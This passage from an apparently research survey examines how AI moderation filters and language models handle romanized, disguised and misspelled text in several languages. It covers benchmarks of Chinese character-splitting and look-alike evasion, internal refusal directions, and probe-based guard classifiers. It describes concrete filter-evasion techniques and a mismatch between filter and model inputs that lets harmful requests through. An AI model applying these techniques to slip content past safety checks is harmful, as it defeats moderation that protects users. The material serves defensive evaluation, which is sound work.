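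Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds*, tested how much accuracy is lost when text is romanized. They trained two small multilingual models on the same documents in six languages, one on the usual scripts and the other on romanized text. They then fine-tuned and tested both models on five tasks, including topic classification and finding names in text. The figures are average scores.

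| Language | Usual script | Romanized | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 77.5 | 77.3 | −0.2 |
| Russian | 78.8 | 78.2 | −0.6 |
| Hindi | 77.6 | 76.5 | −1.1 |
| Vietnamese | 79.3 | 79.0 | −0.3 |
| Chinese | 76.5 | 74.5 | −2.0 |
| Japanese | 72.0 | 69.3 | −2.7 |

Arabic, Russian, Hindi and Vietnamese lost little from romanization, and the differences are within the normal variation between training runs. Vietnamese already uses Latin letters, so its test mainly concerned accents. Chinese and Japanese lost more because many characters share a pronunciation. The romanization method also mattered. In models trained on a single language, Chinese lost 4.3 points with URoman, which uses only basic Latin letters, and 2.1 points with UConv, which keeps accents.

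The losses were mostly in tasks that label individual words. On tasks that classify whole sentences, romanized models did about as well as the others, presumably because the rest of the sentence resolves the ambiguity. This is encouraging for safety classification, which usually concerns whole messages.

But all the romanized text in the experiment came from software that applies the same rules every time. People who type "mai ghar ja rha hu" don't follow fixed rules, so their messages would still differ from the training text. Romanizing everything makes native-script and romanized messages more alike, but a classifier would still need examples of informal spelling. The method also requires training a new model from scratch, which rules it out for a company that only wants to improve an existing filter.

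### Counting the extra alarms

A hypothetical service receives one million messages, of which 1 percent are harmful. A new repair lowers the miss rate by 10 percentage points and raises the false-alarm rate by 0.5 points.

| | Messages | Change in rate | Extra messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 10 points fewer misses | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 0.5 points more false alarms | 4,950 |

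The filter catches 1,000 more harmful messages and wrongly flags 4,950 more harmless ones, almost five for each extra catch. If a moderator needs 30 seconds to check a message, the 5,950 extra flags take about 50 hours. That may be worthwhile for threats of violence but not for mild insults. It also depends on how common harmful messages are. If 10 percent of messages were harmful, the filter with the same repair would catch 10,000 more of them and wrongly flag 4,500 more harmless ones.

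The additional false alarms may not be spread evenly across users. Suppose the service is in India, half of the messages are romanized Hindi, harm is equally common in both halves, and the repair changes only romanized text. All 4,950 additional false alarms would then be among the 495,000 harmless romanized messages. The false-alarm rate would rise by 1 percentage point for people who type Hindi in Latin letters and stay the same for people who use Devanagari.

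Each repair affects a different group of writers. Careless homoglyph mapping garbles Russian and Greek, deleting invisible characters affects Persian and Sinhala, and a Korean spelling corrector may turn typed laughter into words. A team should measure false alarms separately on ordinary messages from each affected group. When only the restored version of a message looks harmful, the team can limit the harm from false alarms by sending the message to a second check instead of blocking it.

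### One text for the filter and the model

A filter can protect the main model only from text that the filter has checked. Suppose a converter misreads the word that makes a romanized request harmful and produces a harmless sentence. If the filter checks the converted sentence but the main model receives the original, the filter lets the request through and the model answers it. If both receive the converted sentence, the user gets a safe answer to the wrong question.

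The filter and the main model can easily share NFC text, because NFC changes nothing a reader can see. Repairs that lose information are harder to share. NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25, so a main model that received NFKC text would answer a question about the wrong number. A model that reads romanized Hindi well might also give worse answers if it received a faulty conversion. In such cases the main model can receive the original, as long as the filter judges both the original and the restored text. This requires running the filter twice, and flagging a message when either version looks harmful will raise the number of false alarms.

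The service should always keep the original text. A moderator handling an appeal needs to see what the person wrote, and a developer needs it to find out whether an error came from the classifier or the repair. The service also needs it to recompute skeletons after a Unicode update, because they change between versions. *BanglaShield* does this even for NFC, storing the earlier text alongside the normalized version whenever the two differ. The saved originals can also serve as training examples of how people actually write.

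## Does a model that can read altered text also judge it correctly?

Neither successful restoration nor labels alone show whether a model misread a message or understood it and misjudged it, so Command A+'s high miss rate on romanized Bangla could have come from either failure.

Two studies, one of disguised Chinese and one of medical messages in Indian languages, asked models for more than a label. In both, the models' failure to read the text seems to explain somewhat more than half of the lost accuracy. A smaller loss remains on messages the model had apparently understood.

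### Chinese characters in pieces

Researchers already knew that disguised text can evade Chinese moderation. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) replaced characters with emojis or similar-sounding characters, and language models became clearly worse at detecting offensive sentences. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then tried to find out where the models fail.

Many Chinese characters consist of smaller parts, and the alterations make use of this. For example, 加 ("add") consists of 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). One kind of alteration splits it into 力口. The other replaces the parts with look-alike symbols from elsewhere in Unicode, such as カロ, two Japanese letters for the sounds *ka* and *ro*.

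People can read these forms easily. Two annotators saw 572 altered characters without context and named the original in 99.13 percent of their answers. However, judging by the published percentages, only about 30 of the 572 were look-alike forms, the kind that models handled less well as text. The researchers also picked forms that seemed readable to them, and they did not test how well people read whole altered sentences.

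The benchmark contains 980 messages from three existing Chinese collections. Each has one of four labels: hostile (an attack on a group), abusive (other insults and threats), benign, or context-dependent (too unclear to decide). The first two count as harmful. The researchers marked the words in each message that indicated its label, then altered only those words, only the context, or both. Models received each version as text or, if they accept images, as a picture of the text.

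Two features of the data make the results harder to interpret. First, the annotators often disagreed about the labels, with an initial Cohen's kappa (κ) of only 0.333. They later settled their disagreements, but a model that gets a label "wrong" may be making the same choice as one of the annotators. Second, one source collection consists of posts whose writers had already swapped in sound-alike characters, so some of the original messages were not in standard form. This may be partly why the models labelled only about 50 percent of the originals correctly.

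### What the alterations cost

Across 12 models and 176,916 comparisons between an original message and its altered version, the miss rate rose by 6.1 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4.7. Of the labels that were correct on the original, 75.7 percent stayed correct. The number of comparisons makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each message appears about 180 times on average. Wang and colleagues allowed for this repetition and still found a clear rise in misses, with a 95 percent interval of 4.9 to 7.3 points.

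They report the increase in the miss rate but not the starting rate. A rise from 10 to 16 percent would let 60 percent more harmful messages through, while a rise from 50 to 56 percent would let 12 percent more through.

| Characters altered | Accuracy lost (points) | Correct labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Context only | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Telling words only | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |

Altering the telling words caused more errors than altering the context. Altering both raised the miss rate by 12.5 points. Surprisingly, models changed 18 percent of their correct labels even when the telling words were intact.

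Some of the lost correct labels are probably due to instability on borderline messages. In a typical 100 comparisons, the models labelled 50 originals correctly. After the alteration, 12 of those labels became wrong, but 7 labels that had been wrong became right, so the net loss was 5 rather than 12.

Accuracy on benign messages also fell, from 89.4 to 78.3 percent. About half of that drop came from models labeling the messages harmful, and nearly all the rest from models labeling them unclear.

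### Images and warnings

A picture of a message bypasses the text tokenizer, so if odd tokens were the only problem, showing the model a picture should solve it. The table gives the share of correct labels that remained correct for a balanced subset of 157 messages, averaged over the three places where the researchers altered characters.

| Input | Prompt | Split characters | Look-alike symbols |
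|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Ordinary | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text | With warning | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Image | Ordinary | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Image | With warning | 79.6% | 81.7% |

Giving models the text as an image made their labels more accurate for look-alike symbols but less accurate for split characters. A likely reason is that カロ looks like 加 but has unrelated code points, whereas 力口 consists of Chinese characters that a text model can recognize. The tokenizer may therefore explain some of the trouble with look-alikes, but models still lost about a fifth of their correct labels when they read these symbols as images. The text averages cover all 12 models and the image averages only the 10 that accept images, but limiting the text results to those 10 changes them by less than 1.5 points.

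When a model reads text from an image, the font can also affect the label it assigns. One test gave two models from the Intern family images of messages fully altered with look-alike symbols. Changing the font from Noto Sans to Noto Serif cut the share of surviving labels from 76.5 to 63.3 percent.

The warning stated that the text might be deliberately disguised, listed common methods, and noted that disguise is not itself a violation. On average it prevented the loss of only 1 to 1.5 percent of correct labels, but the effect varied widely between models. The next table covers text messages in which both the telling words and the context were altered.

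| Model | Split characters | Look-alike symbols | Look-alikes, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.1% | 68.8% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0% | 66.3% | 72.5% |
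| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6% | 60.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% | 64.6% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 53.5% |

Each figure is based on roughly 100 messages, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Intern-S1-Pro is far too large for that.

The warning helped GPT-5.4 mini most, raising its share by almost 17 points. But when only the telling words were split, it lowered the share of correct labels that GPT-5.5 kept from 93.8 to 82.9 percent. The Intern models did worse on fully altered text when the warning included examples of altered characters than when it didn't. Developers should therefore test a warning on the model they plan to use before relying on it.

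### Reading, recovery or judgement

Each model had to return a transcription of the message it was shown, the message the writer intended, a short interpretation and a label. Wang and colleagues then looked for the first mistake. They counted a reading error if the transcription differed too much from the message shown, a recovery error if the intended message differed too much from the original, and a judgement error if both were close enough but the label was wrong.

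On altered messages, 30.4 percent of responses were correct throughout, 24.8 percent had a reading error, 12.0 percent a recovery error and 32.8 percent a judgement error. Judgement errors were the most common kind, but many of them would have happened without the alterations, because the models also mislabelled half of the original messages.

The next table uses the published figures to make a rough correction. It compares the number of correct labels with the number expected if the models had done as well as they did on the original texts.

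| Altered messages, of 100 | Number | Expected correct labels | Actual correct labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and recovered | 63.2 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 1.4 |
| Not read or not recovered | 36.8 | 18.5 | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| All | 100 | 50.3 | 45.3 | 5.0 |

By this estimate, about 28 percent of the loss came after the model had recovered the message. The share depends on how closely a transcription must match the original message, ranging from about 17 percent under the strictest rule tested to 45 percent under the loosest. The estimate also assumes that the messages a model could read were no easier or harder to judge than the rest.

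The matching rules can err in both directions. A model that sees 力口 and transcribes it as 加 has understood the character, but this can count towards a reading error because the instructions asked for a literal copy. This may partly explain why models correctly labelled 40 percent of the "not read or not recovered" messages.

Conversely, the rule for recovery requires only 70 percent similarity, so a model can miss the telling word and still pass. This happens in the paper's example of a judgement error. The model's version of the intended message repeats the split characters unchanged, which looks more like a failure to recover the words. The researchers had already marked the telling words, so they could check whether the model recovered them, which would measure understanding much better.

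### Medical messages in two scripts

Khullar and colleagues studied ordinary messages rather than disguised ones. Of the 3,156 messages to the Indian maternal-health service in their sample, 1,791 are romanized, 1,042 are in native script and 323 are in English. The romanized and native-script messages are in Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. Models labelled each message as an emergency, not an emergency or too vague to tell. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-80B and Sarvam, which specializes in Indian languages.

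Models performed an average of 8.6 percent worse on romanized messages than on messages in native script. The gap varied by model and language. Qwen3-80B's F1 fell from 82.0 to 77.8 when Hindi was romanized, and from 81.8 to 59.5 when Kannada was. GPT-4o lost less than 3 points in each language.

People did not have the same difficulty. Annotators who labelled 200 messages independently agreed almost as well on romanized text (κ = 0.727) as on native script (κ = 0.755). Both values are far higher than the initial agreement on the Chinese messages, which makes errors in this study easier to interpret.

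The reference labels are imperfect. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-80B produced them by majority vote, with access to the medical worker's reply. Compared with 300 labels from clinically trained annotators, the vote had an F1 of 89.8 and identified 86.8 percent of emergencies. The same three models were also among those tested, which may have inflated their scores.

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the organization, which has reached 41 million people. They multiply 41 million by the 56 percent of messages that are romanized and by the 8.6 percent penalty. This wrongly treats the penalty, a fall in F1, as the share of messages misclassified, and it assumes one message per person. The estimate is therefore best taken as a sign that the problem could affect a very large number of people.

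### Symptoms understood, decision wrong

To find out why models failed, the researchers examined reasoning traces, the reasoning that some models write out before answering. GPT-5.1 compared each trace with the message and judged whether the model had understood the message's main medical meaning. Its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (κ = 0.705).

In one example, a patient has stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery, which is an emergency. The model labelled the message as an emergency when it was in Devanagari. When the message was in romanized Hindi, the model mentioned the surgery, pain and fever in its trace, raised the possibility of an infection, and noted that complications after surgery need immediate care. But it chose a middle label, for cases that might be emergencies depending on further facts, because the message lacked information about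 how severe the symptoms were.

The first two columns of percentages below divide the errors on real romanized messages. The last column uses *HealthBench*, a public test of medical conversations, which the researchers prepared in both scripts. It shows how much lower the model's F1 was on the romanized versions, counting only pairs in which it understood both versions.

| Language | Errors on real messages | Not understood | Understood but misjudged | F1 lost when both versions were understood |
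|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 234 | 27.4% | 72.6% | 2.0 |
| Punjabi | 73 | 53.4% | 46.6% | −0.8 (a gain) |
| Marathi | 62 | 61.3% | 38.7% | 8.9 |
| Nepali | 32 | 65.6% | 34.4% | 4.7 |
| Telugu | 153 | 73.9% | 26.1% | 1.0 |
| Kannada | 103 | 80.6% | 19.4% | 11.2 |

The model had understood the message in about 45 percent of all 657 errors. As with the Chinese messages, some of these are medical misjudgements that it would have made in any script.

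The last column deals with that problem by comparing the same question in both scripts, which comes close to the decisive test of the judgement view. F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points, from 74.8 to 70.9. Native-script questions scored about the same as English ones (74.7), so the language itself did not seem to be the obstacle once the model had understood the question.

This is good evidence that a model can understand a text and still misjudge it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The result for Kannada rests on 145 pairs, and Punjabi shows no loss. GPT-5.1 also accepted traces with small distortions, so a model could have missed a word such as "severe" and still passed. A written trace may not reflect everything that determined the label. The model's internal activations are more direct evidence of that.

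### When better reading leads to worse decisions

When GPT-4o mislabeled romanized messages, it often described them as too vague even though they contained enough information. In its explanations, the phrase "lacks specific" appeared 153 times with wrong labels and 6 times with correct ones.

Khullar and colleagues used this pattern to design a fix. The model first labels every message directly. A second step runs only if the model answers "too vague". In that step, the model rewrites the message in clean native script and reasons through it before choosing a label. They compared this with sending every message through the second step. The figures are for romanized messages.

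| Method | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, emergencies missed | Qwen3-80B, F1 | Qwen3-80B, emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct label | 75.9 | 35.7% | 70.5 | 36.1% |
| Second step for every message | 77.7 | 48.3% | 77.1 | 34.7% |
| Second step only if "too vague" | 82.5 | 30.7% | 76.4 | 28.5% |

Rewriting everything raised GPT-4o's F1 but made it miss almost half of the emergencies. A team that looked only at F1 would have adopted a change that made the service more dangerous. The second step combined rewriting with added reasoning, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the missed emergencies.

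The selective method missed the fewest emergencies with both models. It also sent only 24 percent of messages to the second step with GPT-4o and 16 percent with Qwen3-80B. A safety filter could use the same design, but this would not help with harmful messages that the filter confidently labels as safe.

### Before or after understanding?

A rough calculation puts the two studies on the same scale. In the *HealthBench* comparison, romanization lowered F1 scores by 5.4 points on average. If each language started with as many questions as the English baseline, the model understood both versions of about 64 percent of them. A loss of 3.8 points on those questions would account for about 2.4 of the 5.4 points, or 45 percent. The true share could be quite different, because F1 losses on subsets of questions don't add up exactly to the overall loss and the two averages may not cover the same models.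 Still, the 45 percent estimate matches the top of the 17 to 45 percent range estimated from the Chinese benchmark.

Neither study tested a dedicated guard model. Both required models to explain their labels, and the Chinese test also had them write out the intended message first. A guard model that returns only a label doesn't have the help of these steps, so it might label a text without using its intended meaning, even if it could recover that meaning when asked.

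Tests of chat models support this possibility. Bin Safi tested ten small open models and found that even when they could identify what a rewritten harmful request meant, they refused only 18 percent of the time. Most of the other answers were off-topic, though, and only about 1 percent of all responses contained usable harmful content. The models mostly failed to use the meaning of the request, rather than understanding it and complying.

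How often a model misunderstands altered text also depends on the alteration. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) tested five small models on English requests. Look-alike letters caused misunderstandings in 6.3 percent of responses, compared with 36.5 percent when digits replaced letters.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. No published study seems to have measured how well these models both read and judge altered text. The closest evidence covers only reading. *RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models disguised Chinese messages that pointed to a website, and the models recovered the address in 35.2 to 95.2 percent of cases.

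If newer models read altered text better, they should make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors will probably be failures of judgement. The Indian results show this pattern across languages. Models misunderstood romanized Hindi much less often than romanized Kannada, and most Hindi errors came after the models had understood the message.

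## Do internal safety features respond to meaning or to script?

A model's internal vectors are more direct evidence of how it represents a message's meaning than its labels or explanations are. If a message produces similar vectors in two scripts, a detector that works on one version should also work on the other. Experiments suggest that the vectors are similar when the model was probably trained on plenty of text in both forms, and less similar for rare languages. The amount of training text in a language seems to matter more than the script itself.

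### Directions, probes and features

Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two per message. Suppose the vectors for harmless English messages average (1, 1) and those for harmful ones average (4, 2). Subtracting the first average from the second gives (3, 1), the direction from harmless to harmful messages. In chat models, researchers call this difference the *refusal direction* because it also tracks the model's tendency to refuse.

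A linear probe computes its score as a weighted sum. It can use the direction's numbers as the weights, which makes the score 3x + y. The English averages score 4 and 14, so a developer might set the threshold halfway between them, at 9. The table applies this English probe to two invented languages.

| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | Difference | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | 4 and 14 |
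| A | (0, 3) | (1.5, 3.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 and 8 |
| B | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | (−1, 3) | 7 and 7 |

In language A, the difference points the same way as in English but is half as long. The average harmful message scores 8, so the probe does not flag it. Lowering the threshold to 5.5 for language A would fix that, but the narrower gap leaves less room for variation between messages. In language B, the difference is at a right angle to the English one, so harmful and harmless messages get the same score and no threshold can separate them. The model still represents them differently, but a developer would need a new probe to tell them apart.

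*Cosine similarity* expresses the angle between two directions as a number. It is 1 for English and A, which point the same way, and 0 for English and B.

A *sparse autoencoder* gives a more detailed description. It is a separate network that learns to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few *features* from a list of thousands. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, so a feature for doctors would be active for both "doctor" and डॉक्टर. To compare two texts, researchers can calculate the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. If each text has 15 active features and they share 11, the overlap is 11 ÷ 19, or 0.58.

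### The same language in two scripts

Serbs write their language in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and fixed rules convert one to the other without changing the wording (*lekar* and лекар both mean "doctor"). *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the two versions of the same sentences in five Gemma models and found an average feature overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts. Rewording a sentence in the same script gave an overlap of 0.54, so changing the script altered the features slightly less than paraphrasing did. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

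That test used only 30 sets of sentences. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, repeated it with 300 professionally translated sentences and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3:

| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
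| Language, script and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

The Latin and Cyrillic versions of a Serbian word have entirely different tokens but activate mostly the same features in the model, so changing the tokens doesn't by itself destroy the meaning.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for romanized text. The researchers used software to romanize text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese, then compared which parts of four Llama and Gemma models were active on each version. The overlap was mostly below 0.3 between native and romanized text, and near zero between romanized text and English. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi activated a largely separate set of parts. The gap persisted in the larger models, which could translate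 romanized text fairly well.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers counted different things. Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only *language-associated units*, the neurons and features that are active mainly for one language. They identified these units by entropy, a measure of how evenly a unit's activity is spread across languages. With four languages, a unit that is equally active in all of them has an entropy of 2 bits, while one with 97 percent of its activity in Hindi and 1 percent in each of the others has about 0.24. The method keeps only low-entropy units, so it would discard an ideal "doctor" feature, which would be equally active in every language.

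The discarded units are the ones most likely to carry shared meaning. Verma and colleagues took the neurons associated with Hindi only when it is written in its native script and replaced their activations with averages from English, and the model switched to fluent English. These neurons therefore seem to help determine which language the model writes, and a lack of overlap among them doesn't show that the model failed to recognize what a message is about.

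The amount of training text could explain some of the remaining difference. Serbian websites use both scripts, so a model has probably seen many words in both. Karne argues that romanized text is largely artificial and rare in training. That is doubtful for Hindi, which people often romanize, but it may be true of the spellings in the experiment. Standard conversion rules turn घर ("home") into *ghara*, with a final vowel that Hindi speakers don't pronounce and don't usually type, so a model could have seen *ghara* only rarely even if it had seen *ghar* often.

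Verma and colleagues reject this explanation because the larger models could translate the romanized text. But a model may be able to translate a spelling it has rarely seen. To settle the question, a researcher could count all active features in one model for Serbian in both scripts, Hindi as people type it in Latin letters, and Hindi as software romanizes it. If exposure is the cause, the Hindi romanized by people should overlap with Devanagari much more than the Hindi romanized by software does.

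### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

Romanized spellings can appear inside a model even when neither the input nor the output uses Latin letters. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to convert words from one script to another and inspected the intermediate steps with the logit lens. This method applies the model's final output calculation to an earlier layer, which gives the token the model would produce if it stopped there. When Llama 2 converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" to Devanagari, the Latin pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari letters. Latin pieces also appeared when the target script was Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek.

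The researchers treat these pieces as a sign of what information is available, not as proof that the model depends on it. The task also involved writing in another script, whereas a classifier only has to read. The result is therefore weak evidence that romanized messages are easy to classify, and the high miss rates on romanized Bangla suggest that they are not.

In the same study, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could barely distinguish sentences in native script from romanized ones in the early layers, but did so almost perfectly in the later layers. A few components in those later layers control which script the model writes. When the researchers copied the activity of five attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention step, from a run with a Devanagari prompt into a run with a romanized one, the model answered all 70 romanized test prompts in Devanagari. Copying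 five random heads never had this effect. A harm probe on a late layer may therefore pick up a strong script signal along with the meaning.

### Feature labels that don't hold in another script

Developers can't inspect thousands of features by hand, so they have a language model label them. The model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "diseases and conditions". Someone might then use a feature labelled "violent content" to flag violent text. Karne tested whether features with such labels also work in other languages and scripts.

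The test used features whose labels described content and that were active for both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. It then measured how often these features were inactive for other versions of the sentence. The table gives these misses for an early and a late layer of Gemma 3, along with rough shares of web pages.

| Version of the sentence | Share of web pages | Missed, layer 16 | Missed, layer 53 |
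|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 40–45% | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 6–7% | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin | 0.2–0.3% in both scripts | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 0.2–0.3% in both scripts | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed sentences in Serbian Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Serbian Latin. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active for a sentence about a skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Other failures occurred only in Serbian Latin, as when a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" missed a sentence about infectious diseases.

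The order of the miss rates matches the exposure view. English is the most common on the web, followed by Russian and then Serbian. One estimate puts Serbian web use at about 70 percent Latin and 30 percent Cyrillic. Russian also uses Cyrillic, so the model has seen plenty of Cyrillic text, but that was apparently not enough. The model may need examples of each language in each script.

The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than the table suggests, because Karne selected features that already worked in English and Russian. A more general feature might also have taken over where a specific one failed, and Karne did not measure harm detection. But the failures were not apparent from the labels, so anyone who uses a labelled feature as a safety alarm should test it in every language and script the service receives. Karne warns that newer tools, which describe a whole activation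 vector in words, could have the same weakness.

### The direction of refusal across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated refusal directions for 14 languages. They are a separate team from the one behind SinoGlyphBench. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests, sampled 128 of each per language, and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups, as in the two-number example.

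The directions were nearly parallel across the major languages, including German, Thai and Chinese, which use three different scripts. But harmful and harmless requests were usually less clearly separated in languages other than English, much as in language A.

The researchers measured this with the *silhouette score*. For each request, *a* is its average distance from requests of its own kind, and *b* is its average distance from requests of the other kind. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, so if *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

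| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Script can't explain this pattern, because German uses Latin letters yet had the lowest score of the five languages with Llama. The scores also can't be used as a substitute for miss rates. Yoruba scored higher than German with two of the models, although all three models refuse harmful requests less reliably in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's moderate score to harmful requests forming a compact group that isn't well separated from harmless ones.

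The 14 languages included only one with very few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found exceptions to the parallel pattern. All three use Cyrillic, but Belarusian is a Slavic language, Tajik an Iranian one and Bashkir a Turkic one. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one. The scores for separation were also very different:

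| Language | Silhouette score | Direction at the layer chosen for English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | Reference |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | Closely aligned |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | Diverges |
| Tajik | 0.065 | Diverges |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | Nearly at a right angle (cosine −0.01) |

At layer 30, where the comparison took place, Bashkir behaves like language B in the example, so an English probe would be almost useless for it. But the Bashkir and English directions are more alike in later layers, around 35 to 40. For Tajik, the best match is earlier, around layers 20 to 25. The model seems to have some relevant information in both languages, but a probe at a fixed layer may miss it.

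Belarusian may have done better because it is closely related to Russian or because it has more digital resources than the other two languages. Translation quality may also have contributed. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian and some knowledge of Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones. If a translation lost the word that made a request harmful, the two groups would overlap even in a model that understood Bashkir perfectly.

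A refusal direction also measures a step after the recognition of harm. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model could recognize a harmful request without that information reaching the part that refuses. This fits Bin Safi's finding that models can often recover the meaning of rewritten text but do not act on it.

### A classifier on the layers that languages share

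If some layers represent meaning in much the same way across languages, a probe should work best there. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, a different team from the one that studied romanized text, built a harm classifier on this idea. They first gave every layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 a *U-Score*:

U-Score = average similarity of a sentence and its translation − average similarity of unrelated sentences

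Each layer's score is the average cosine similarity between translations minus the average between unrelated sentences, so averages of 0.8 and 0.3 give a score of 0.5. Without the subtraction, a layer that gave every sentence nearly the same vector would get a near-perfect score. Layer 57 of 81 scored highest, so the shared representation was strongest well before the output. The researchers averaged each prompt's token vectors at this layer and fed the result into a small network that labels prompts as harmful or harmless.

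They trained the network on 2,800 English examples and their translations into about half the languages in the study. OmniGuard, as they call the classifier, labelled 86.22 percent of prompts correctly over 53 natural languages. The choice of layer made a large difference on four tests of toxic comments:

| Layer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 64.4% |
| 57, chosen by U-Score | 73.4% |
| 75 | 68.3% |
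| Last | 59.1% |

OmniGuard averaged 81.9 percent on translated tests in languages absent from its training data, compared with 75.1 percent for a version of the guard model PolyGuard trained on the same selection of languages. Those averages also include artificial codes, which the model handles much less well.

Some of OmniGuard's advantage may come from flagging more text. Several of the tests consist entirely or almost entirely of harmful prompts, so a classifier that flags everything would score close to 100 percent on them. The four tests of toxic comments also include harmless text, and on these the standard version of PolyGuard was about 1.5 to 3 points more accurate than OmniGuard. Before choosing OmniGuard, a developer would need to compare the two classifiers' miss rates at the same false-alarm rate.

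OmniGuard has a clearer advantage in speed. It reuses activations that the main model has to compute anyway, so the extra work on one set of test prompts took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard model. It also avoids relying on a small guard model that may not understand text the main model does. However, it can't help when the main model doesn't understand the text either, and its accuracy was generally lower in languages where Llama was worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones. It also requires access to the main model's activations, which companies that use a model through an online service usually don't have.

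Verma and colleagues obtained most of their translations from Google Translate, which normally writes each language in its standard script. The results therefore don't show how OmniGuard would handle romanized Bangla or split Korean syllables. A developer could extend the method by calculating the U-Score for pairs of standard and romanized sentences. The calculation needs no harm labels and would show whether the layer that aligns languages also aligns different ways of writing one language.

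### What Korean typos do to a model

Activations can also reveal that a message contains altered text, whether or not the message is harmful. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studied this with typing errors. A slip on a Korean keyboard can change a letter inside a syllable block or break the block apart.

The researchers took 35,030 four-choice questions from Korean exams and added five kinds of typo at five rates, from 5 to 25 percent of the syllables (or of the spaces, for missing spaces). This produced 875,750 altered questions. The answer options stayed in standard form, so any loss in accuracy had to come from the typos in the question. The table shows the accuracy lost by four models with 2.4 billion to about 8 billion parameters, averaged over the five rates.

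| Typo | Example | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 감기 ("a cold") → 검기 | 2.8–3.7 |
| Missing final consonant | 감기 → 가기 ("going") | 3.0–4.2 |
| Repeated letter | 감기 → 감ㅁ기 | 1.0–1.9 |
| Letters out of order | 감기 → ㄱㅁㅏ기 | 3.3–5.8 |
| Missing space | 한국 사회 ("Korean society") → 한국사회 | 0.1–0.3 |

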